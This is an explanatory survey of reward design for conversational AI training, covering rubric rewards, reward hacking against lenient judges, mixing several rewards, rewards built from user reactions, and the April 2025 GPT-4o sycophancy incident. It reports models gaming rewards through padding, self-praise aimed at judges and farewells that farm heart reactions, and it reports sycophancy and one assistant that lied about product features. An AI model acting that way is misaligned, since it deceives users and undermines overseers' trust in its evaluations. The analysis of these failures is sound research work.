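Gains from training with simulated users can carry over to real ones. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that tests with people confirmed the gains from one such project, UserRL. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to improve the simulated users. They train a model to write messages that a judge can't tell from those of a particular real person, given that person's earlier messages. Human and automatic evaluations both favoured this model over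 models trained to reproduce the person's actual reply.

Even with more realistic simulated users, researchers would still have to decide what to reward. AT-GRPO's simulated user was fine-tuned on a million examples of real players' conversations, which raised the correlation between the lengths of its chats and those of real players from −0.46 to 0.74. It was a fairly good model of when people stop talking, but training against it produced longer conversations that people enjoyed no more than before.

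## Rubrics and several rewards in place of one score

With a rubric, developers split the judgement of a reply into weighted criteria and have a judge model decide which ones the reply meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the criteria for each question from a reference answer, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). If brevity matters, the model's instructions ask only for an optional criterion about it.

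### From a checklist to an advantage

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward for reply $i$ as

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_{ik} + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_{ik})}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The verdict $g_{ik}$ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion $k$ holds for the reply and 0 if not. The weight $w_k$ is positive for things the reply should contain and negative for things it should avoid. The reward lies between 0 and 1, and GRPO turns it into an advantage in the usual way.

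Suppose a developer writes five criteria for judging replies to the learner driver's message. Replies A, C and D come from the earlier example. Reply E is new: "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard. What went wrong? Many people need several attempts. You could book more lessons, watch some videos or take a mock test, and you can retake the real one tomorrow."

| Criterion | Weight | A | C | D | E |
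|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses sympathy | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Asks what went wrong | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Suggests a way to prepare | 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions that many people need several attempts | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| Blames the user | −3 | no | no | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| **Advantage** | | +0.27 | +0.27 | −1.63 | +1.09 |

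Reply E gets full marks and four times the advantage of reply A. But it asks what went wrong and then gives advice without waiting for the answer. If learners have to wait two weeks between tests, the reply also gives the user false information. The judge applied the rubric correctly, because no criterion covers either fault.

### Judges that give credit too easily

Judges also make mistakes. To separate the two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions and graded its replies twice against the same rubrics, once with the judge that supplied the training reward and once with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). In some runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%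 in both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the policy had newly met according to the training judge. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weaker judge on medical questions, showed much the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter one.

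The rate could rise just because real improvements run out, which leaves mistaken credit as a larger share of the new credit. But the weaker judge's reward also kept rising after the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

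The 53,447 mistaken credits fall into three groups. In 36%, a criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit though the reply met only some of them. For instance, if a criterion says "names the user's feeling and asks about its cause", a lenient judge might pass "that must be really hard" on its own. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the reply only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea in place of the one required. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

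Consulting three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten replies, and compute how likely the policy is to write those same replies with and without the rubric in view. The average difference per token,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\Big)\right],$$

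moves towards zero as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. It correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward in the four main runs, and it peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weaker judge, the training reward gave no such signal to stop. However, $\Delta$ only measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal anything that the rubric leaves out.

### Lists that reward presence

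A stronger judge did not solve the problem of incomplete lists. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model and the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The preference for the original model is more striking because its answers were shorter, and judge models often favour longer ones.

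On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while 8.6% was for criteria that checked whether claims were true or something was absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria they met fell slightly. The answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

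It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer could go wrong. Even the doctors who wrote HealthBench's rubrics put 76.1% of the weight on what an answer should contain. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can meet a criterion about advising the user to see a healthcare provider by adding a boilerplate disclaimer. In emotional support, a criterion about professional help could similarly lead a model to mention counselling in every reply.

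The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setting once and relied on models to judge overall quality. The judge also matters, because replacing the weaker one with the stronger reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### Rules against learned tricks

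A policy can also learn to praise its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge can give high scores to responses that assert their own correctness. The paper flagged such responses by searching for typical phrases, then had a judge grade them again with instructions not to reward the claims alone. A stricter version of the judge has to quote supporting text for every criterion about content. This should make it less likely to reward claims of correctness or content that a response only implies, but a padded response can still contain plenty of text to quote.

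Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For open-ended requests, K2 also acts as its own critic, comparing its responses in pairs against several sets of rubrics, including one designed specifically to prevent reward hacking. Like GRPO, the update compares each response's reward with its group's mean, but it minimises a squared error and does not divide by the standard deviation.

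When one model is both writer and critic, the critic may share the writer's blind spots. Moonshot continually trains the critic on tasks with checkable answers to keep it accurate. This may well improve its judgement of facts and logic, but it won't necessarily help it notice flattery.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used more than 10,000 rubrics and wrote additional ones to penalise tricks they had seen the policy learn, including sycophancy. *CARE* (2026) updates rubrics during training, rewriting a criterion when the policy exploits a loophole in it and adding one when no criterion covers the new behaviour. Both approaches can respond to a trick only after someone or something has detected it.

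*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes some criteria at random at each training step, so the policy has no fixed list to exploit. This could discourage the policy from catering to the judge's quirks on particular criteria, but it can't supply a missing criterion. Reply E meets all five criteria in the example, so it would score 1.00 whichever ones the program dropped.

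*Eat Your Precision* (2026) targets padding more directly with an objective for precision. Its evaluation measures how much of the rubric a response covers and whether every part of the response is necessary, counting repetition, filler and pleasantries against it. That standard suits technical answers better than conversation, where a pleasantry may be what the user needs.

Developers can't easily test these repairs in ordinary training, because a judge has several biases at once and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a judge, which let them reproduce the exploitation reliably and identify when it began. They also tried using an agent to detect that moment from the training logs.

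### Rubrics that change during a conversation

A fixed rubric would value sympathy as highly in the learner driver's tenth message as in the first. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* has a model write a new rubric at every turn, with criteria under three headings: understanding the user's situation, responding to their feelings, and helping them move forward. If $w_d$ is the weight of heading $d$ and $\bar s_d$ the reply's average score on its criteria, the reward is

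$$r = \sum_d w_d\, \bar s_d, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1.$$

Suppose a warm reply scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 under the three headings, and a practical reply scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 might suit the first message, and they give the warm reply the higher total, 0.68 to 0.54. Weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 might suit a later request for a plan, and they give the practical reply the higher total, 0.71 to 0.45.

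The rubric writer is an 8-billion-parameter model. It was first trained on 1,500 example rubrics, then with GRPO on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. Its reward was higher when a judge using its rubric gave the preferred reply a higher score. The researchers then froze it and used its rubrics in place of the original rewards in RLVER and MICA, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. The table shows scores before and after this change on the SAGE and EMPA tests, with three models as the test judge.

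| Test judge | SAGE: RLVER | SAGE: MICA | EMPA: RLVER | EMPA: MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.5 → 91.4 | 79.0 → 87.4 | 26.1 → 95.8 | 52.1 → 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.1 → 98.9 | 83.5 → 97.8 | 14.7 → 83.5 | 28.1 → 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0 → 96.5 | 82.5 → 94.8 | 19.2 → 38.4 | 25.4 → 36.7 |

The scores improved under every judge, but the size of the gain on EMPA depends heavily on the judge. The highest EMPA scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a relative of the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model that graded replies during training. When fifteen people with backgrounds related to psychology chose the best of three replies, they also favoured the version of RLVER with changing rubrics, picking it 51.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for ordinary RLVER and 23.9% for MICA.

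Both the changing weights and the changing criteria raised the score. On SAGE, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the score fell from 91.4 to 64.2 when the three headings had equal weights and to 41.6 when the criteria were fixed. It was 28.2 with a rubric writer that had not trained on human preferences.

Even so, the finished rubrics match people's preferences only moderately. On 166 new pairs, the reply that people preferred scored higher 59.4% of the time, tied 11.5% of the time and scored lower in the rest. The rubrics also tended to give feelings the most weight until about the eighth turn, when understanding began to count for more. Training conversations lasted eight turns, so the policy was probably trained mostly with rubrics that gave feelings the most weight.

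### Adding rewards together

Developers often want a reply to have several qualities that need different scoring methods. The simplest approach is to take a weighted sum of the scores, $R_i = \sum_k w_k r_{ik}$, and let GRPO normalise the total. The weights are then a misleading guide to how much each score matters, because a score affects the advantages only to the extent that it varies within the group.

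If politeness and accuracy have equal weights but politeness scores vary much more within a group, the update will mostly favour polite replies. Early in training, a score tends to vary this much if the policy can easily raise it, for example by adding a courteous phrase.

This dominance may not last. Once every reply is polite, the politeness scores tie and differences in accuracy decide the advantages. The damage lasts when the easy score can keep rising, as with length, or when raising it lowers another score. Standardising the scores separately before adding them would give both equal influence, but it would also magnify small differences in whichever score varies least.

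*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the plain average of four scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. One small network predicts all four scores for each response. The prompts were 7,000 attempts to provoke harmful or rude answers, and GRPO used groups of four with no KL penalty. For a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, the combined score rose from 0.54 to 0.66, although the four scores listed for the original model average 0.51. Safety improved most, from 0.42 to 0.70.

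Averaging the scores with equal weights can still rank a harmful response above a safe one. A harmful answer might score 1 for courtesy, clarity and ease of use but 0 for safety, for an average of 0.75. A curt refusal might score 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 1 on the same measures, for an average of 0.55. The large gain in safety suggests that this did not usually happen in training. But the network that supplied the reward also scored the results, so the experiment can't show whether the policy became safer or only learned to produce responses that the network scores highly.

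### MORE's adaptive weights

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, found a clearer conflict between goals in customer service and sales calls at ByteDance. The model must work out facts such as a customer's credit limit or the interest on a loan, and also sound natural. When the researchers trained it with rewards for both goals, it did worse on each than when they trained it on that goal alone. Training also became less stable, with the standard deviation of reasoning accuracy rising from 0.02–0.04 to 0.07–0.08.

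Their method, MORE, trains for the goals in separate stages. The model first practises recalling customer details and doing calculations, tasks whose answers a program can check. The trainers then freeze a copy as the reference model, so the KL penalty discourages the policy from losing those skills while it learns to sound natural. Huang and colleagues also trained in stages, starting with strict instructions and moving on to creativity and empathy.

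In the second stage, MORE combines several scores from DeepSeek-R1, including naturalness, consistency and coverage of the customer's needs. It measures how strongly each score pulls on the model's parameters, ranks the scores by the size of that pull, and sets the weights to

$$\lambda_j = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}(j) - 1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of scores. With four scores, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Using ranks makes the weights less sensitive to noise in the measurements.

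However, the score with the strongest pull gets the largest weight, so the formula can increase that score's dominance. If two scores pull with strengths of 10 and 1, equal weights leave the ratio at 10 to 1, while MORE's weights of 1 and 0.5 make it 20 to 1. The results fit this pattern. Removing the adaptive weights lowered the naturalness score from 1.65 to 0.97, by far the largest change, and the reasoning score only from 1.55 to 1.44.

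DeepSeek-R1's scores served as both training rewards and test measures, but annotators also preferred MORE to three other trained models on a sample of 241 replies. In a 14-day trial, MORE raised the share of people who completed a transaction by 16.53% relative to the existing sales system, which followed a fixed script. The trial therefore mainly shows the advantage of replacing a script with a trained language model. It does not show how much the adaptive weights contributed or whether the customers were better off.

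### Spoken dialogue

In spoken conversation, a sensible answer can still fail because it comes at the wrong moment. A model may interrupt when the user pauses to think, stop talking because the user murmured "uh-huh", or carry on when the user tries to interrupt. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that takes both sides of a recorded conversation as input. It writes one assessment of the content and another of the timing, then gives a score of 1 only if both are acceptable. Good content therefore can't make up for constant interruptions, as it could if the score were a sum.

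The reward model was right about 77.3% of real conversations between people and machines, compared with 68.2% for GPT-4o. The percentages reported for this test all fit a sample of 44 conversations, which would make the lead four conversations. On artificial conversations like those in its training data, the model was right 98.5% of the time. A version trained without the small amount of real recordings did almost as well on the artificial conversations (97.5%) but was right about only 56.8% of the real human–machine ones.

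Chen and colleagues have not yet used the reward to train a dialogue model. The strict rule could make training with GRPO difficult. If a policy gets the content right half the time and the timing right a fifth of the time, independently, it gets both right in one attempt out of ten. In about 43% of groups of eight, every attempt would then score 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Chen and colleagues suggest using the two assessments as separate rewards, which would provide more information but would again require deciding how to weight the two.

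### PrefBERT and long answers

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) kept a single score for long answers but based it on a reference answer. Their reward model, PrefBERT, has only 150 million parameters. It predicts a rating from 1 to 5 from the reference and the new answer, which is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. They used PrefBERT with GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the result with that of training with a larger, general reward model that doesn't use a reference.

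| | Before training | General reward model | PrefBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | 53.2% | 71.6% | 70.7% |
| Rated 4 or 5 by people | 37.8% | 31.7% | 51.0% |
| Average length (words) | 194 | 710 | 258 |
| Answers with structured formatting | 28.9% | 66.8% | 81.3% |

With the general reward model, answers reached the maximum length within 60 steps. GPT-4 rated them as highly as answers from the model trained with PrefBERT, but people liked them less than the original model's answers, so GPT-4's ratings alone would not have revealed the failure. Training with PrefBERT limited the growth in length but led to even more formatting.

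Four of the paper's authors rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one. The overall figure of 51.0% is also puzzling, because it is lower than the figures for all three separate sets of questions (60%, 55% and 55%). A more basic limitation for dialogue is that PrefBERT does not take the user's message as input. It can only score a reply against the reference, and a joke and a serious question may both be good replies to the same message.

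### Paying for length

Developers can also charge for length directly, by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ for each token:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda\,|y_i|.$$

The penalty determines how much each extra token must add to the rest of the score to be worth including. Reply E scored 0.25 more than reply A and is about 25 tokens longer, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.01 per token to put A ahead. At that rate, a useful 20-token suggestion would lower the score by 0.20, more than the 0.17 it adds by meeting the criterion about preparation. A penalty high enough to discourage the padding would therefore discourage the useful suggestion too.

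Group normalisation can make even a tiny penalty powerful. If all the replies in a group have the same score before the penalty, then

$$A_i = -\frac{|y_i| - \mathrm{mean}(|y|)}{\mathrm{std}(|y|)},$$

and $\lambda$ cancels out. The shortest reply gets the highest advantage whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.00001 per token. Such ties can be common with rubrics. At one point in training in *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses had full marks in 41.2% of groups, leaving only length penalties and other extra terms to separate them. Once a policy has mastered its rubric, a small charge for length can thus become the main thing it learns from.

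Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would keep a small penalty small. Another option is to penalise only responses that exceed a length limit. Kimi K2's developers set a token budget for each type of task, then cut off and penalise responses that exceed it. Within the budget, a shorter response earns no bonus, so the policy gains no reward by dropping a useful sentence or an honest expression of doubt. But the limit doesn't discourage padding that fits within it, and the type of task only roughly predicts how long a response a particular user wants.

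## Rewards in deployed assistants: user reactions and personality training

A company with millions of users can score responses by how users react, without hired raters or a rubric. Users tap a thumb or heart icon, ask for another answer, thank the model, complain or leave. These reactions come from the people the assistant is meant to help and cost almost nothing to collect. But most users never react, and those who do may have reasons unrelated to the quality of the last response.

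Few companies publish the update method behind a deployed assistant. Meta says it used a variant of GRPO to train its character chatbots, while OpenAI says only that it used reinforcement learning for ChatGPT.

### From a reaction to a reward

GRPO needs a score for every response in a group, and a user normally sees only one. Developers therefore train a model to predict the reaction. For a conversation $x$ and a response $y$ it outputs a number $u(x,y)$, and $\sigma(u)$ is the predicted probability that the user reacts. Training minimises

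$$-\big[s\log\sigma(u) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u))\big],$$

where $s$ is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. If the model predicts a heart with probability 0.2, the loss is 1.61 when the user taps one and 0.22 when the user does nothing.

Each example contains a single response, unlike a rater's comparison. A user with good news may tap a heart under almost any reply, and a user with a tax question under none, so the predictor can predict reactions well just by recognising the kind of conversation. GRPO subtracts the part of the reward shared by the whole group, but a predictor that has mainly learned to recognise conversations will provide little information about which reply is better.

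In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single replies instead of pairs. They took a dataset of human comparisons, kept one reply at random from each pair and labelled it by whether it had won. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs. However, raters had judged every reply in that dataset, whereas real users choose when to react.

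A user's next message gives more information than a tap on a feedback button, and a language model can turn it into a label. *WildReward* (2026) uses a scale on which a 4 requires the user to build on the response with evident enthusiasm. "Okay, next question" counts as unclear, and the labelling model may then raise or lower the label according to its own opinion of the response. This produces more usable labels, but some reflect the model's judgement rather than the user's. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it from 0 to 100 only if it is, so a vague reaction doesn't have to receive a middling score.

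### What BlenderBot's users did next

An earlier study, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024), compared several user reactions to the same chatbot. It used conversations between the public and BlenderBot from August 2022 to January 2023, with 3.1 million messages from each side. It labelled each of the chatbot's messages good or bad based on what the user did next, then trained a small model to predict the label.

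The study sampled 20 responses and used the predictor to pick the one most likely to get the desired reaction, without any reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers compared the picks with BlenderBot's ordinary responses, and GPT-3.5 labelled the behaviours shown in the responses. The first column of figures is the percentage of comparisons the picks won minus the percentage they lost.

| What the predictor looked for | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
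|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply from the user | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| A reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 words or more, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

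Only the 20-word and joyful proxies produced responses significantly better than the ordinary ones at the 5% level. Choosing responses likely to get any reply did not improve quality and made the responses more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that these responses provoked users into answering once more. A long reply is also an ambiguous sign, since the user may have been provoked into a tirade.

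The joyful proxy halved the share of controversial responses. A chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice, so this isn't purely a gain. All the proxies increased requests for information, which keep a conversation going whether or not the chatbot needs the answer. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 responses per row. The rise in unfriendliness from 9.0% to 12.5% would then be only seven responses, but the fall in controversy is harder to attribute to chance.

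### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues included a predicted user reaction in the reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more closely associated with users coming back. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. But people who like the chatbot may both tap hearts and return, so the association doesn't show that training for hearts would bring users back.

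The researchers trained the predictor, P[Love], on a million responses. They raised the share of responses with hearts to 10%, because the training data would otherwise have contained very few. They tested the predictor on ten past versions of Meta's model, none trained directly for hearts. Its average score for each version on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts.

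The training reward combined P[Love] with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The training method, which was not GRPO, had the 70-billion-parameter policy write four responses to a prompt and then train on the one with the highest reward, with a KL penalty. The three versions of the policy differed only in the weight on P[Love], and each then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

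| | No weight on P[Love] | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is relative to a very low rate and amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses, while the helpfulness score, an average over a whole set of prompts, fell by 16%. The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

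The most visible trick for earning hearts was saying goodbye, and the version that weighted hearts most heavily overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When one user returned to an old conversation with a greeting, a model trained for hearts replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

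In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart reaction. People often tap a heart as they leave, when the message on the screen tends to be a goodbye. The predictor learned to associate farewells with hearts, so the policy produced more farewells. A reward for keeping a simulated user talking would have discouraged the same phrases. Response length changed by only 2%.

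P[Love] still worked as a predictor here. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, and the live rate of hearts rose too, whereas in ordinary overoptimisation the score would have risen without a matching rise in hearts. Because users gave more hearts to the version that says goodbye at the wrong time, a live test that counted only hearts would have selected it.

Han and colleagues warn that P[Love] used alone would over-weight "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". It was also poor at telling factual from non-factual responses. They suggest, but had not tested, rewarding a response for being likely to get a heart only when its helpfulness score is already high, so that a goodbye could be rewarded when the user is leaving.

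### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals. This training makes higher-rated responses more likely, as GRPO and many other methods do, but OpenAI doesn't name the method it used.

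The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in reward weights can reverse a preference between two replies. Suppose a user announces a plan to resign tomorrow, and one reply applauds while another asks about savings. The primary reward scores the question 0.2 higher, and the thumbs reward scores the applause 0.5 higher. If the primary and thumbs rewards are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the question leads by 0.06 overall. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 puts the applause ahead by 0.01, a tiny lead that GRPO's normalisation would then magnify.

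OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The explanation is plausible, since human raters also lean slightly towards agreement. But OpenAI's account includes no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from that signal. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI had several warnings before the launch, but none was decisive. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. Meanwhile, the offline tests looked good, and the small group of users randomly chosen to try the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users'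 approval, and it launched the model.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because the new reward used thumbs ratings, which are also among the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces more flattery, which then appears as an improvement in the test results.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

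### Reactions in a supporting role

Meta's developers reached a similar view of thumbs ratings while building chatbots that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions, the last deployed in April 2025. The developers trained predictors for several user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user continues within ten minutes, but decided against using these predictors directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

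The predictor of user reactions had four biases. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favours wordy answers over questions. Thumbs-up also tend to come at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the predictor also favours flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by type of request, for instance between romantic role-play and image requests, so the predictor can score well by recognising the type. It also relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation. Subtracting the group's mean would remove much of the last two biases but none of the first two.

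The main reward therefore came from a model trained on annotators' comparisons. The predicted reactions only helped to rank candidate responses for supervised fine-tuning. Users' reactions can still influence the model this way, but the policy can't keep adjusting its responses to raise the predictor's score.

For reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues first used an online version of DPO, which compares pairs of newly generated responses, and later a variant of GRPO. In a live test of two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same data, engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people used the chatbot, was 1.52% higher for the GRPO model than for the DPO model. Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO learns more because it uses the scores of all the responses. Comparisons of update methods on real users are rare, but this one gives no margin of error and measures only usage.

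The annotator-based reward also failed once. A reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth, which measures how much chatbot users used it, fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The exact thresholds are based on a handful of releases, but the disagreement between the two sets of prompts was a useful signal that didn't require a live test.

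Emoji use also jumped around version 12. To find the cause, the developers removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They conclude that the policy copies the style of earlier messages in the conversation and that training amplifies the habit. The reward model may also have favoured an excited tone that tends to accompany emojis and remains when they are removed. To fix this, the developers cleaned the conversations used as prompts. They similarly cleaned training examples and prompts to reduce stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", which cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

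### Ratings that come before the consequences

A user can rate advice within seconds, but its results may take days to appear. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements collected during the interaction can therefore be incomplete or misleading. For example, a user who likes a draft message to a friend may rate it before the friend has read it.

*RLHS* (2025) produced this failure by training Llama-2-7B with PPO to advise shoppers in a simulated marketplace. When feedback came immediately, shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while their real benefit fell below zero. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that a product had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted when it did not. When feedback came after a simulation of what happened next, the assistant admitted such shortcomings. This fix depends on simulating the consequences correctly, which is far easier for a missing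 product feature than for a quarrel between friends.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It used a language model to identify conversations in which the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a thumbs-up more often than average.

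The ratings depended on whether users had noticed the harm. Users still gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. They rated conversations well below average when they had acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that was not theirs, and in many of these they expressed regret. In a separate sample, some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then said that it didn't sound like them and that they wished they had trusted their own intuition. Thumbs ratings can therefore reflect harm, but only if the user recognises it and comes back to report it.

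The study did not train a model on these ratings, though it warns that doing so could create bad incentives. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The comparison therefore shows that risky conversations are popular, but not whether the risky part is what users liked.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A reward built from such choices would favour sycophancy and would not account for the later harm to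 human relationships that the paper's title describes.

Waiting longer before measuring only partly helps. Han and colleagues point out that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict from a particular response. Returning also doesn't necessarily mean that a user is better off, since people also return because they have come to depend on an assistant.

### The goblin metaphors

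A reward for personality can go wrong even when it isn't based on user reactions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that first became noticeable after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a check of its verbal habits found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

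The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 and clearly came from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for knowledge. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

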